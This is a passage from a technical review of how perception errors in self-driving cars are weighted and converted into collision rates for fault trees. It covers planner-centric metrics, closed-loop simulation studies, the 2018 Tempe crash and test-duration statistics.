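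The scores also varied with the driving situation, in ways an analyst could misread. At night, the mean average precision of a lidar detector called Noah fell from 0.65 to 0.39, but its median PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning was easier at night because there were fewer objects, especially pedestrians. In rain, both measures got worse.

Noah's median PKL was 0.14 for a stationary car and 1.15 in the lowest band of moving speeds, but only 0.26 in the highest. A crash at high speed is more likely to kill, so PKL cannot replace a severity estimate.

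Guo and colleagues used medians to limit the influence of outliers. That makes sense for a benchmark, but in a fault tree the outliers may account for most of the harm. A detector that is nearly perfect in 99% of frames and misses a pedestrian in the rest can have an excellent median score.

An extreme case shows that a larger change in the plan is not always more harmful. With no detections, the mean PKL on the validation set was about 55. When Guo and colleagues placed a ring of five phantom cars 3 m from the vehicle, PKL was 199. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the second is probably a median. Still, the detector that misses everything scores far better on PKL, even though a car with no detections will drive into whatever is ahead, while one that detects phantom cars all around it will probably just stop.

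### Large detours and small collisions

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object to PKL because the size of a change in the car's path doesn't always match the severity of its consequences. They describe a car that makes a large detour around a phantom traffic cone and another that makes a slight detour and hits a real one. The slight detour changes the path less but has the worse consequence. Sometimes the change has no consequence, for example when a car could pass an obstacle equally well on either side and an error makes it switch sides.

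Their metric, named TIP after the paper's title, requires a planner that assigns a utility to each possible action. Utility is a number that combines goals such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic rules, driving smoothly and making progress. The planner picks the action with the highest expected utility. To compute TIP, an analyst does the following:

1. Run the planner on the real objects, and record its best action and the alternatives it considered.
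2. Run it on the reported objects, and add any new alternatives to the list.
3. For each alternative, calculate how much better the best action from step 1 is, first on the real objects and then on the reported ones.
4. Take the largest drop in that advantage as the score.

In symbols, with a* for the best action on the real objects and EU for expected utility:

TIP = minimum over alternatives a of {[EU(a*) − EU(a)] on reported objects − [EU(a*) − EU(a)] on real objects}

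The TIP score is zero or negative, and lower is worse. In one of Li and Yang's examples, a cone stands to the left of a car's path, but the detector places it in front of the car. Hitting a cone has a utility of −10 and braking hard has a utility of −5. Driving on is better than braking by 5 given the cone's actual position, but worse by 5 given its reported position, so TIP is −10.

Li and Yang also show that only part of a perception error affects the planner's choice between two actions. They treat the error as a vector and split it into a component that changes the comparison between the actions and one that does not. In the cone example, the first component accounts for a third of the squared error.

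TIP is closer to a measure of consequences than PKL, because a collision has a large negative utility. But TIP measures the change in the planner's preference, which can differ from the loss on the road. Suppose we set the collision penalty to a more realistic −1,000 and compare the phantom obstacle with a missed one.

| Invented utilities: collision −1,000, hard braking −5 | Cone beside the path, reported in it | Cone in the path, reported beside it |
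|---|---|---|
| Best action on the real objects | Drive on | Brake |
| Its advantage on the real objects | 5 | 995 |
| Its advantage on the reported objects | −995 | −5 |
| TIP | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| What the car does | Brakes for nothing | Hits the cone |
| Utility lost on the real road | 5 | 995 |

TIP is the same for both errors, although one loses 199 times as much utility as the other. The bottom row is more useful for a fault tree because it compares the two actions in the world as it is. An analyst could calculate that row from the same planner runs, but would still need to convert it from utility to a probability of harm.

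TIP can also be large when the car's behaviour does not change. If a car passes between two phantom cones without altering its path, the phantoms have still made the planner rate that path lower. A developer may want to know about errors that nearly change the planner's decision, but such an error cannot cause a collision by itself if the car drives exactly as it would have without it.

One experiment shows how a planner-based weight can improve on distance. A car travelling at 14 m/s fails to detect a stationary obstacle ahead. Its planner limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, so it needs about 30 m to stop. PKL and a distance-weighted average precision both penalise a miss more the closer the obstacle is. TIP penalises a miss most at 30 m, because the car could just have stopped from there if it had detected the obstacle. At 20 m or 25 m it would have crashed even with a detection, so the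 miss causes less extra harm, although braking from 20 m would still have made the impact less severe.

Li and Yang work at QCraft, a self-driving company, and tested TIP with the company's own planner and detector. In many scenes, PKL was almost zero but TIP was substantial. In one, a phantom would have made the car brake with a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of −76.4 m/s³, when the usual limit is around −1. PKL and TIP were more alike in how they changed during training. Neither improved much after the seventh of 15 rounds, while NDS tended to improve throughout.

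They also asked 10 drivers to judge a total of 258 pairs of scenes on which TIP and another metric disagreed. The drivers sided with TIP over PKL 61% of the time and over NDS 82%. The advantage over PKL is modest, and both percentages, like the 79% in the earlier study, measure opinions about danger.

### Comparing the metrics with driving in a simulator

A closed-loop test, where the car's actions affect what it perceives next, can check the metrics against collisions. Schreier, Renz and colleagues ran such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator, for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, which gave 16 detectors. They paired each detector with the same planner, PlanT, and ran it on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. They then calculated how closely each offline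 metric correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions.

| Offline metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average orientation similarity | 0.74 | 0.89 |
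| Final displacement of the plan | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The displacement metrics are planner-centric. They measure how far, in metres, the path planned from reported objects is from the path planned from real ones, either on average or at the end of the path. Both predicted collisions less well than plain average precision did, so Schreier and colleagues warn against relying on planner-centric metrics alone.

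Average precision weighted by the inverse of distance predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955. It correlated less with the driving score than unweighted average precision did. Schreier and colleagues explain that the weighting favours cautious detectors, which cause fewer collisions but complete less of the route. The result supports the idea that near objects matter most, at least in this simulator.

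The study did not test PKL or TIP. Li and Yang criticise measures like displacement most directly, because a 2 m swerve into an empty lane scores the same as a 2 m swerve into a lorry. The poor result for displacement is consistent with their objection, but a utility-based metric might have done better or worse.

The sample of 16 detectors is also small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.77 from 16 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.92, and one of 0.90 has an interval of about 0.74 to 0.97. The real uncertainty is larger because pairs of detectors that share a design are not independent. Including half-trained detectors probably raised all the correlations, just as including weak entries did in the nuScenes challenge. Schreier and colleagues stress that another planner might depend on different properties of the detections.

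Even a correlation of 0.955 would indicate only which detectors are likely to lead to more crashes in CARLA with PlanT. It would not show how often any of them would lead to a crash on a road, so it would not give the probability of a basic event.

### Planning KL-divergence and object criticality

In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared PKL with the object criticality model, which weights objects by distance and motion. They randomly selected 1,000 moments from nuScenes, ran one detector on them, and kept those with usable results. They repeated the comparison after adding up to three phantom cars near the vehicle, and again after deleting up to three correct detections. They combined the criticality model's weighted precision and recall into a single F1-score.

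The two metrics agreed only weakly. On the detector's unmodified output, the linear correlation was 0.21 and the rank correlation 0.32. Agreement was strongest after deleting detections in scenes with four or fewer cars, where both correlations were close to 0.6. With added phantoms, they stayed between 0.2 and 0.3. PKL was more sensitive to phantoms and the criticality score to misses. PKL also combines both kinds of error in one number, so you cannot tell from it which kind a detector is prone to.

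In one scene, a car turns right at an intersection while two others pass in front of it. Deleting the nearest car from the detector's output lowered the safety-weighted recall from 0.998 to 0.720, as one would expect. But PKL improved from 3.67 to 3.31, because the plan made without the nearest car was closer to the correct plan than the one made from the detector's full output.

The detector's other mistakes had probably moved the plan in one direction, and deleting the car moved it part of the way back. For a second detector, which made fewer mistakes that affected the plan, deleting the same car worsened PKL from 0.68 to 4.50. The effect of a miss on the plan therefore depends on what else the detector got wrong in the same frame, and scoring each error separately and adding up the scores may not give their combined effect.

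Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both metrics indicate safety and that engineers should use them together. Their evidence is that both scores got worse when they added errors near the car. They had no collision records to compare the scores with, so the study cannot show which metric is right where the two disagree.

*Object criticality for safer navigation* notes that PKL measures distance from the ideal path, and that a small distance can still be unsafe. In a test on ten nuScenes sequences, the detector REG had a higher average precision than the camera-based FCOS3D (0.45 against 0.32), but its mean PKL was far worse (79 against 4). The paper attributes this to PKL's sensitivity to size, heading and speed. REG's mean PKL is also worse than the 55 that Guo and colleagues cite for detecting nothing, although the scenes were different.

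Discarding the low-criticality objects that REG reported lowered its mean PKL from 79 to 44. These objects should hardly have affected the driving, so part of REG's bad score seems to come from the learned planner reacting to things it should have ignored. Keeping every highly critical object, even those REG reported with low confidence, made PKL slightly worse on average because it let in more phantoms. But in one scene it restored a bus that REG had otherwise missed, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one.

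### Planning-aware average precision

Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues work at TIER IV, a company that develops automated driving software. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), they put some knowledge of planning into the metric itself, so that nobody needs to run a planner to compute it. Their planning-aware average precision changes the rules for deciding whether a detection is correct:

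- It excludes objects hidden behind others, on the grounds that they usually have little effect on the plan.
- It compares the nearest surfaces of the real and reported objects. If the reported surface is more than 0.5 m further away than the real one, the detection does not count. The 0.5 m represents the safety margin that planners commonly keep.
- It measures the remaining position error at the four corners of the box rather than its centre, so a wrong angle matters more for a lorry than for a bicycle.

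Reporting an object as too near is less serious under these rules, because the car will tend to stop early. To test the rules, Tanaka and colleagues moved correctly labelled objects by 0.6 m and had a planner drive with the altered positions in nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark where a higher driving score is better.

| Change to the reported objects | Ordinary mean average precision | Planning-aware version | Driving score |
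|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Within 20 m, moved nearer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Within 20 m, moved further away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved nearer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved further away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For objects within 20 m, the new planning-aware average precision works as intended. It and the driving score fall sharply only when the objects seem further away than they are, while ordinary average precision is the same whether they seem nearer or further away.

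The metric accounts for distance much less well. Moving far objects further away reduced the planning-aware score to 25.0, almost the same as for near objects, but the driving score hardly changed. Tanaka and colleagues write that the metric represents this difference well, but their figures do not support that. An analyst who used the metric as a weight would greatly overstate the harm from position errors beyond 20 m. The shift of 0.6 m is also just above the 0.5 m margin, where the metric is most sensitive.

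Excluding hidden objects is risky for a different reason. A child behind a parked van has no effect on the plan until she steps out, but a detector that detects part of her earlier gives the car more time to react.

The metric changes the ranking of real detectors. Of the six that Tanaka and colleagues tested, BEVFusion had the highest ordinary score, 68.4, but a planning-aware score of only 26.0. CenterPoint had the highest planning-aware score, 36.9, despite an ordinary score of 56.3.

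### A new planner changes the weights

Li and Yang note that any planner-centric metric can give different results for the same detector output if the planner changes. They advise comparing only scores from the same planner, and verifying the planner thoroughly before using it to judge a detector.

Their braking experiment shows how large the change can be. The comfortable car needs about 30 m to stop from 14 m/s, while a version they tested that can brake at up to 6 m/s² needs about 20 m. If a detector misses a stationary obstacle until it is 25 m away, the comfortable car hits it and the other one stops in time. A software update that raises the braking limit to 6 m/s² therefore changes every miss that ends between 20 m and 30 m from a collision to a delay, at least at that speed. An update that lowers the limit for comfort changes those delays back to collisions, and the detector's test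 results don't reflect the difference.

A manufacturer that uses such weights in a fault tree therefore has to record which planner produced them and recompute them after each update that could affect the response to objects. Recomputing them takes time. *Object criticality for safer navigation* limited its test to ten sequences because computing PKL under many settings was slow. Closed-loop testing is slower still. Schreier and colleagues needed three days to test one detector on their routes, compared with about four minutes to compute the offline metrics from the recordings.

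A perception team can compute metrics that need no planner, such as object criticality, braking demand and planning-aware average precision, before a planner exists. The team can also use them to compare detectors over several years on the same scale, and can share the results with a customer whose planner is secret. These metrics are also easier to inspect, because their assumptions are in a formula instead of in the weights of a neural network.

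But these metrics still contain assumptions about how the car will respond. For example, the 4 m/s² threshold for a critical miss is the hardest that the comfortable car can brake. If the weights stay the same when the planner changes, the analyst would not need to sort the detector's errors again, but the fault tree would still need new numbers, such as separate estimates of how often errors in each class of braking demand lead to a collision with the new planner.

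### The Tempe crash

All these metrics are meant to weight errors in what a detector reports. On 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, after its sensors had detected her. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car hit her at 9:58 p.m. as she walked her bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk.

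The system sensed the pedestrian nearly six seconds before the impact. An NTSB report quoted by Streetsblog (2019) found that it never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Its label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that while she was labelled a vehicle or a bicycle, the system predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car. According to *Blind Spot*, each new label also reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

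*Blind Spot* reports that 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object. It then identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned that plan. The car was travelling at 40 mph with 1.2 seconds left, but it only began to slow down gradually, because Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering, which behaved erratically.

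The braking-demand formula gives a rough estimate of how much harder the car had to brake because of the delay. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 21 m away, travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s). If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond, the car would have had to decelerate at about 10 m/s² to stop in time, close to the limit of its tyres. When the sensors first detected her, the car was about 100 m away, assuming the same speed, and braking at 1.7 m/s² would have been enough.

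A miss rate would count Herzberg as detected, even though the system in Tempe got her class and predicted path wrong. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) distinguish uncertainty about whether an object exists from uncertainty about its state, such as its speed, and uncertainty about its class. They also report that the voting draft of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, required at least false negative and false positive rates as evidence of adequate perception, with other metrics optional. Neither rate would reveal the errors made in Tempe.

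PKL in its original form would probably not reveal it either. The network's input shows the outlines of detected objects but not their classes, so changing a label from vehicle to bicycle would affect the score only if the outline changed. Running Uber's own prediction and planning software on the detections could have exposed the fault, since that software made the path depend on the label. This is an argument for using the vehicle's real planner, despite the extra work of recomputing the weights.

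A fault tree for the crash needs separate branches for objects the system misses and for objects it detects but whose paths it predicts wrongly. That second branch would also need the probability that nobody steps in. Fortune (2019) reported that the safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

Uber later revised the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

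## From safety-relevant misses to a collision rate

A fault tree for collisions needs a collision rate per hour, which none of the weights described so far provides. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye calculate this rate from perception errors and traffic data. MTBF is the mean time between failures, which here are collisions, so it equals 1 divided by the collision rate.

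### Errors that change the planner's decision

In the model, a perception error is safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision. A phantom object, or a real one reported as closer than it is, can make the car brake hard for no reason (a Type I error). A missed object, or one reported as further away than it is, can stop the car from braking when it should (Type II). If the resulting collision could reach severity S2 or S3, the error is also severe.

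For a car following another, an analyst can check for a Type II error with three distances: the real gap, the gap that perception reports, and the safe gap under the RSS rules. The error counts if

reported gap > safe gap > real gap

Suppose the safe gap to the car ahead is 60 m and the real gap is 45 m. If the detector reports 55 m, the 10 m error does not count as safety-relevant, because the planner still receives a gap below 60 m. A report of 65 m does count. A complete miss is treated as a report of an infinite gap, so it counts too, but it would not if the real gap were 70 m.

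Oboril and colleagues then multiply and add:

collision rate = sum over both error types of (rate of safety-relevant errors) × (probability of a situation in which such an error causes a collision)

In a fault tree, this is an OR gate over the two types, with an AND gate under each. The probability is the exposure. The model leaves out planning errors, on the assumption that a safety layer based on RSS prevents them.

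### Exposure on German motorways

Oboril and colleagues estimated exposure for three speed ranges using HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They treated a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the time to collision was under five seconds.

| Speed range | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
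| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All speeds | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

A car is therefore in a dangerous situation about 20% of the time. The paper uses 19.9% in its results, but in one place it gives this total as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range. The middle range accounts for 57% of the total because cars spend most of their time in it, even though slow driving is dangerous more often. The paper suggests instead that the slowest range contributes most to the collision rate.

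A later model gives a rough check on these figures. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) treats each dangerous situation as an event with a beginning and an end. For the HighD data at 100–130 km/h, it estimates that a hazard lasts 4.2 seconds on average and that 18 seconds pass before the next one. A car would then spend about 19% of its time in a hazard, close to the 17.6% in the table. The agreement shows the arithmetic is consistent, but both estimates use the same recordings and nearly the same definition of danger.

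Oboril and colleagues ignore phantoms in this calculation. In the HighD traffic, a phantom would have to cause hard braking for more than a second to have noticeable consequences. At 130 km/h, a phantom lasting one second could cause a severe collision only if the vehicle behind were less than 20 m away. An analyst would need to recheck whether phantoms can be ignored in city traffic or on a road with more tailgating.

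### How many severe misses are acceptable

The target comes from the accident rate of human drivers. German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres driven. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident per 130,000 hours of driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists other possible benchmarks that fit ISO 21448, such as the acceptance criteria of comparable established systems.

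For a rounded target of one severe collision in 100,000 hours, the acceptable rate of severe misses is

10⁻⁵ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one in 20,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues suggest that automated cars should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, which lowers the limit to between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. Their text also gives a looser limit of 10⁻⁴ for matching human drivers. By their own formula, that would lead to a collision every 50,000 hours, well short of the human figure.

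Detector tests report the probability of a miss per object or per frame, so an analyst has to convert it before comparing it with an hourly limit. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, give a formula:

misses per hour = (probability of a miss) × (probability that an object is present) / (length of a time step in hours)

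They choose the time step to match how long an error must last before the car acts on it, and use half a second in their example. If an object is always present, 5 × 10⁻⁵ misses an hour corresponds to a miss probability of about 7 in a billion per step. A detector with 90% recall misses one object in ten. Most of those misses are harmless, so the comparison overstates the detector's shortfall, but it shows how large a gap the weighting has to account for.

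### From 17 missed frames to a collision every 25 minutes

Oboril and colleagues also used the model to calculate a collision rate from a detector's errors. They found no public perception dataset from motorways that was large enough, so they tested PointPillars, a lidar detector, on 1.4 hours of drives recorded by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The detector had three severe misses, which covered 17 of the 25,200 frames.

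17 frames / 1.4 hours = 12.1 missed frames per hour

12.1 × 0.199 = 2.4 collisions per hour, or one every 0.4 hours

The paper mistakenly gives the first result as 12.1 errors per second. The rate is about 240,000 times the limit for matching human drivers. Oboril and colleagues chose PointPillars, an academic lidar-only detector with a recall of about 90%, to show how the model works. They expect a production system with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

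A car that misses the same vehicle in six consecutive frames can hit it only once, but counting frames treats each one as a new chance to crash. If the analyst instead counts the three misses as three events, the event rate is 2.1 an hour, and the predicted collision rate falls to 0.43 an hour, or one collision every 2.3 hours.

The number of frames also depends on the recording equipment. The Lyft data contains five frames a second. At ten, the same three misses would have covered about 34 frames, and the model would have predicted twice as many collisions from identical driving. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that a single miss lasting 500 frames and 100 misses lasting five frames each give the same error rate, although they are very different on the road.

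Event counts need a separate correction because a longer miss is more likely to overlap with a hazard. With the hazard timings estimated by Popov and colleagues, the chance of overlap is about 23% for a one-second miss and about 53% for a ten-second miss. Multiplying the event count by 0.199 regardless of duration would treat both misses as equally risky.

### Errors in the collision rate

The misses in the calculation come from Lyft's test drives, but the exposure comes from motorway traffic in Germany. A detector may miss different things in the two places, and the model can't show this. The motorway data also describes human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a longer gap would spend less than 20% of its time in danger. HighD may be too small even for human drivers. Oboril and colleagues report that its speed distribution still changed considerably with each recording they added.

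*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier hazard model to distinguish intersections from open road and speeds above 15 m/s from lower ones. With the same probability of overlooking a hazard everywhere, fast driving on open road produced more serious accidents than fast driving through intersections. At low speed, where the model allows only minor accidents, intersections were worse, so a single average for the whole network would hide both differences.

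Multiplying the factors also assumes that misses are as common in dangerous situations as elsewhere. Heavy rain can break this assumption, since it makes vehicles harder to detect and stopping distances longer. If misses were three times as frequent in dangerous situations as in safe ones, 43% of them would fall in the dangerous fifth of driving time, and the collision rate would be about twice the model's estimate. Misses could also be rarer in dangerous situations, because the vehicles that matter most are often close and easy to detect.

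The model also corrects for harmless situations twice. A miss meets the condition "safe gap > real gap" only if the car is too close to the vehicle ahead, so the count already excludes misses in harmless situations. Multiplying the count by 0.199 reduces it again for the same reason. If all three Lyft misses happened in real danger, the model should predict 2.1 collisions an hour instead of 0.43.

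Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid this as the harm-rate identity does, by counting hazardous behaviour only within the situation. For the Lyft recording, the analyst would divide the three misses by the hours of dangerous driving only. If 0.28 of the 1.4 hours were dangerous, the rate during that time would be 10.7 misses an hour, and multiplying by 0.199 would again give the correct rate of 2.1 an hour.

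The actual calculation is harder to correct because the Lyft data lacks detailed speeds. Oboril and colleagues assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the test car was driving at the speed limit. Some of the three misses may have been harmless at the real speeds, so some discount is reasonable, but it should reflect how often a car approaches a stationary vehicle at full speed. On a motorway, that is surely much less than 20% of the time. The paper suggests a separate branch for this case.

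It also describes the worst-case assumption as giving a lower bound on the time between collisions. But counting the situation twice raises the estimate, so 0.4 hours is not a reliable lower or upper bound.

The largest uncertainty is in the last factor of the harm-rate identity, the probability of harm given an error. Oboril and colleagues assume that every severe miss in a dangerous situation ends in a collision. In the 2022 hazard model, Popov and colleagues assume that a hazard detected late leads to an accident once or twice in 10,000 cases. They had no suitable data for this probability, so they tried a range of values.

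The result depends directly on it. A car in their model meets about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours. If it overlooks one in 10,000, or about 150, the modelled probability of an accident is almost 2%. If every overlooked hazard led to an accident, there would be about 150 accidents. The two models count different things. In the second, the car notices at least 99% of overlooked hazards after a short delay, and almost all of these end without an accident. Still, an analyst who took the miss rate from one model and the accident probability from the other could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

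### How many hours of testing

Three misses are also too few for a precise estimate. If they are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in 1.4 hours is 0.6 to 8.8. The model's time between collisions could then be from 0.8 to 11 hours, before accounting for the errors above. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) advises modelling complete misdetections separately from ordinary measurement errors, because misdetections usually have the most severe consequences. It also advises quantifying the uncertainty in the estimated misdetection rate.

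A good detector makes the problem worse, since it produces hardly any misses to count. If relevant misses occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁵, the test must be long enough that a detector at exactly that rate would get through it without a miss only 5% of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / (5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 60,000 hours

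This is almost seven years of continuous driving, or 6 million km at 100 km/h, without a relevant miss. A detector that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail the test. One with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass about 74% of the time.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) reaches a somewhat lower figure with Bayesian statistics. It starts from a standard prior that represents ignorance about the error rate and updates it with the test result. A limit of 10⁻⁷ errors an hour then requires 19.2 million error-free hours, and a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would require about 38,000. With a slightly different prior, the method gives the same answer as the classical test, so part of the reduction comes from the choice of prior.

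They prefer the Bayesian method because people misread the classical one and wrongly take a 95% confidence level to mean that 95% of the detectors that pass are good enough. Suppose one detector in five meets the limit, and that detectors that meet it pass half the time and those that miss it pass 5% of the time. Out of 100 detectors, 10 good ones and 4 bad ones would pass, so 29% of the approved detectors would be unsafe.

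The test hours must also match the conditions of use. In the example by Berk and colleagues, the weather is sunny 65% of the time, rainy 15%, cloudy 15% and snowy 5%, so 3,000 of 60,000 test hours would have to be in snow. The team must fix the length of the test in advance, because stopping when the results look good biases the estimate.

Berk and colleagues let the analyst decide which errors are safety-relevant. Their examples include misses, phantoms, large errors in position or speed, and wrong classifications. The analyst therefore has to settle the definition before the test starts. A team that counts only misses for seven years and then decides that wrong speeds matter too would have to go back through all the recordings.

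Redundant sensors can greatly shorten the test if their errors are independent. Berk and colleagues consider three identical sensors whose combined output is wrong only if at least two are wrong at once. Under independence, each sensor needs only 40 error-free hours to show that the system meets the limit of 10⁻⁷. But at an error rate of 10⁻⁷ per sensor, a correlation of 0.00001 raises the system's error rate by a factor of about 7 million compared with independence. The team would have to show that the correlation is tiny, which could require a lot of driving.

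### Raw, weighted and closed-loop rates

An analyst could enter any of several numbers for the same detector. The first row of this table assumes that each Lyft frame contained one object and that the detector missed 10% of these objects.

| Calculation from the Lyft recording | Collisions per hour | Time between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Every missed object counts as a collision | 1,800 | 2 seconds |
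| Severe missed frames × 0.199 | 2.4 | 25 minutes |
| Severe misses as events × 0.199 | 0.43 | 2.3 hours |
| Severe misses as events, situation counted once | 2.1 | 28 minutes |

The raw rate is easy to measure and requires no judgement about which errors matter. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) uses it to argue that an image classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car whose acceptable failure rate is once in 10⁹ images. This treats every misclassified image as a failure of the car. If the raw rate meets the target even under this assumption, the analyst may not need to weight errors by their effect on safety.

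But the raw rate is a safe upper bound only if it covers every type of error that can cause harm. A miss rate excludes phantom objects, wrong speeds and bad predictions, and the Tempe crash would have counted as a success. It also excludes planner errors. In the 2022 model by Popov and colleagues, overlooking one hazard in 10,000 gives an accident probability of almost 2% over 9,100 hours. If the safety monitor instead fails for one in a million hazards the car perceives correctly, the probability exceeds 80%, because the monitor has to work for all 1.5 million hazards.

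The 2025 model gives a similar but less extreme result. Driving-policy failures alone led to an accident with a probability of over 3%, compared with about 0.2% for perception failures alone. Popov and colleagues note that one input is a failure rate and the other a probability, so the comparison does not prove that planners are the greater danger. But it does show that a perfect detector would leave a large part of the fault tree unchanged.

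A safety-weighted error rate is closer than a raw one to the input required for the basic event, and the tree still shows what caused the collision. But a wrong weight can make the rate too low, so the analyst has to record the rule for deciding which errors are relevant, the planner or safety distance used in that rule, and whether the count already includes exposure.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* converts its safety-weighted score, which is not a rate, into collisions per year at an intersection, to estimate the benefit of vehicles sharing what their sensors detect. It assumes a linear relation between the score and the number of collisions, and in one scenario estimates a fall from 7.67 collisions a year to 3.32. The slope should depend on how much collision numbers vary as perception improves. The paper instead uses the random variation expected in a yearly count, which would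 exist even if perception never changed. It calls for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies.

A closed-loop collision rate includes the planner's response, so it accounts for errors that the car corrects a moment later. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines it as the share of simulated episodes that contain a collision. This is a probability per episode, so a fault tree also needs the frequency of such episodes on the road. The result already combines perception, planning and the situation, so it replaces a whole branch of the tree. Entering it as a basic event and multiplying by exposure again would repeat the double counting described above.

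The number of simulated runs limits how low a collision rate they can demonstrate. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested perception pipelines on 155 simulated routes, three times each, and counted missed braking episodes, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions. The paper says the experiment characterizes braking behaviour, not driving safety. Even if none of the 465 runs had ended in a collision, the result would show only that the collision rate is below 0.64% of such runs, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one collision in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 simulated hours without a collision.

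Simulated hours are cheaper than real ones, but they are useful only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that make real sensors fail. Berk and colleagues (2018) point out that developers must know those conditions in advance and prove that the simulation is valid. They found no simulation method at the time that could do this for perception as a whole.

A more practical use of closed-loop tests is to measure the probability that a severe miss causes harm, which the other methods assume. A team could take the severe misses from recorded drives, replay each one in a simulator with the real planner, and count how many end in a collision. If 20 out of 100 do, the 95% confidence interval for that probability is about 13% to 29%. This is precise enough to replace the assumed values, which range from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, if the 100 misses are typical of those on the road.

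## Missed frames in sequence and errors that are not independent

A detector examines each camera image or lidar scan separately, so it can find a car in one frame, miss it in the next and find it again a tenth of a second later. The vehicle usually doesn't react to such a gap, because a tracker sits between the detector and the planner. It links detections of the same object across frames and estimates the object's current position. When the detector misses the object, the tracker keeps reporting a predicted position, and drops the object only after a set number of misses in a row.

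A fault tree should use the probability that the vehicle loses an object for long enough to cause harm, which a miss rate per frame doesn't measure. The motorway model of Oboril and colleagues counts one long miss the same as many scattered ones. To distinguish them, an analyst needs to know how many missed frames it takes to cause a crash and how likely misses are to occur in consecutive frames.

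### Fourteen missed frames

Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, worked this out for a single hazard: an automated car approaches a stopped car and has to brake. They used the lidar detector PointPillars, with KITTI recordings from clear summer days in a small city. Their car drives at up to 40 km/h, its detector processes ten frames a second, and its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. They reached the critical number of misses in three steps:

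1. The car should brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop 4 m short of the obstacle. From 40 km/h, it has to start braking about 35 m away and takes about 5.5 seconds to stop, or 55 frames.
2. If the tracker drops the stopped car, the planner sees an open road and may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². The worst moment for this is 19.65 m before the obstacle, where 0.48 seconds of acceleration is enough to make a crash unavoidable.
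3. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. The tracker needs nine misses to drop the car in the first place, so the detector must miss at least 14 frames.

The second step is easy to check. A car braking as planned is travelling at about 7.9 m/s when it is 19.65 m away. If it then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left. At 2.86 m/s², the hardest braking the study allows, it needs 15.4 m to stop.

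Salay and colleagues then treat every approach with 14 or more missed frames as a crash, whatever the order of the misses. This is cautious. Two separate runs of nine misses, for example, add up to 18 but do no harm, because each interrupts the braking only briefly. If the detector misses each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least 14 misses is:

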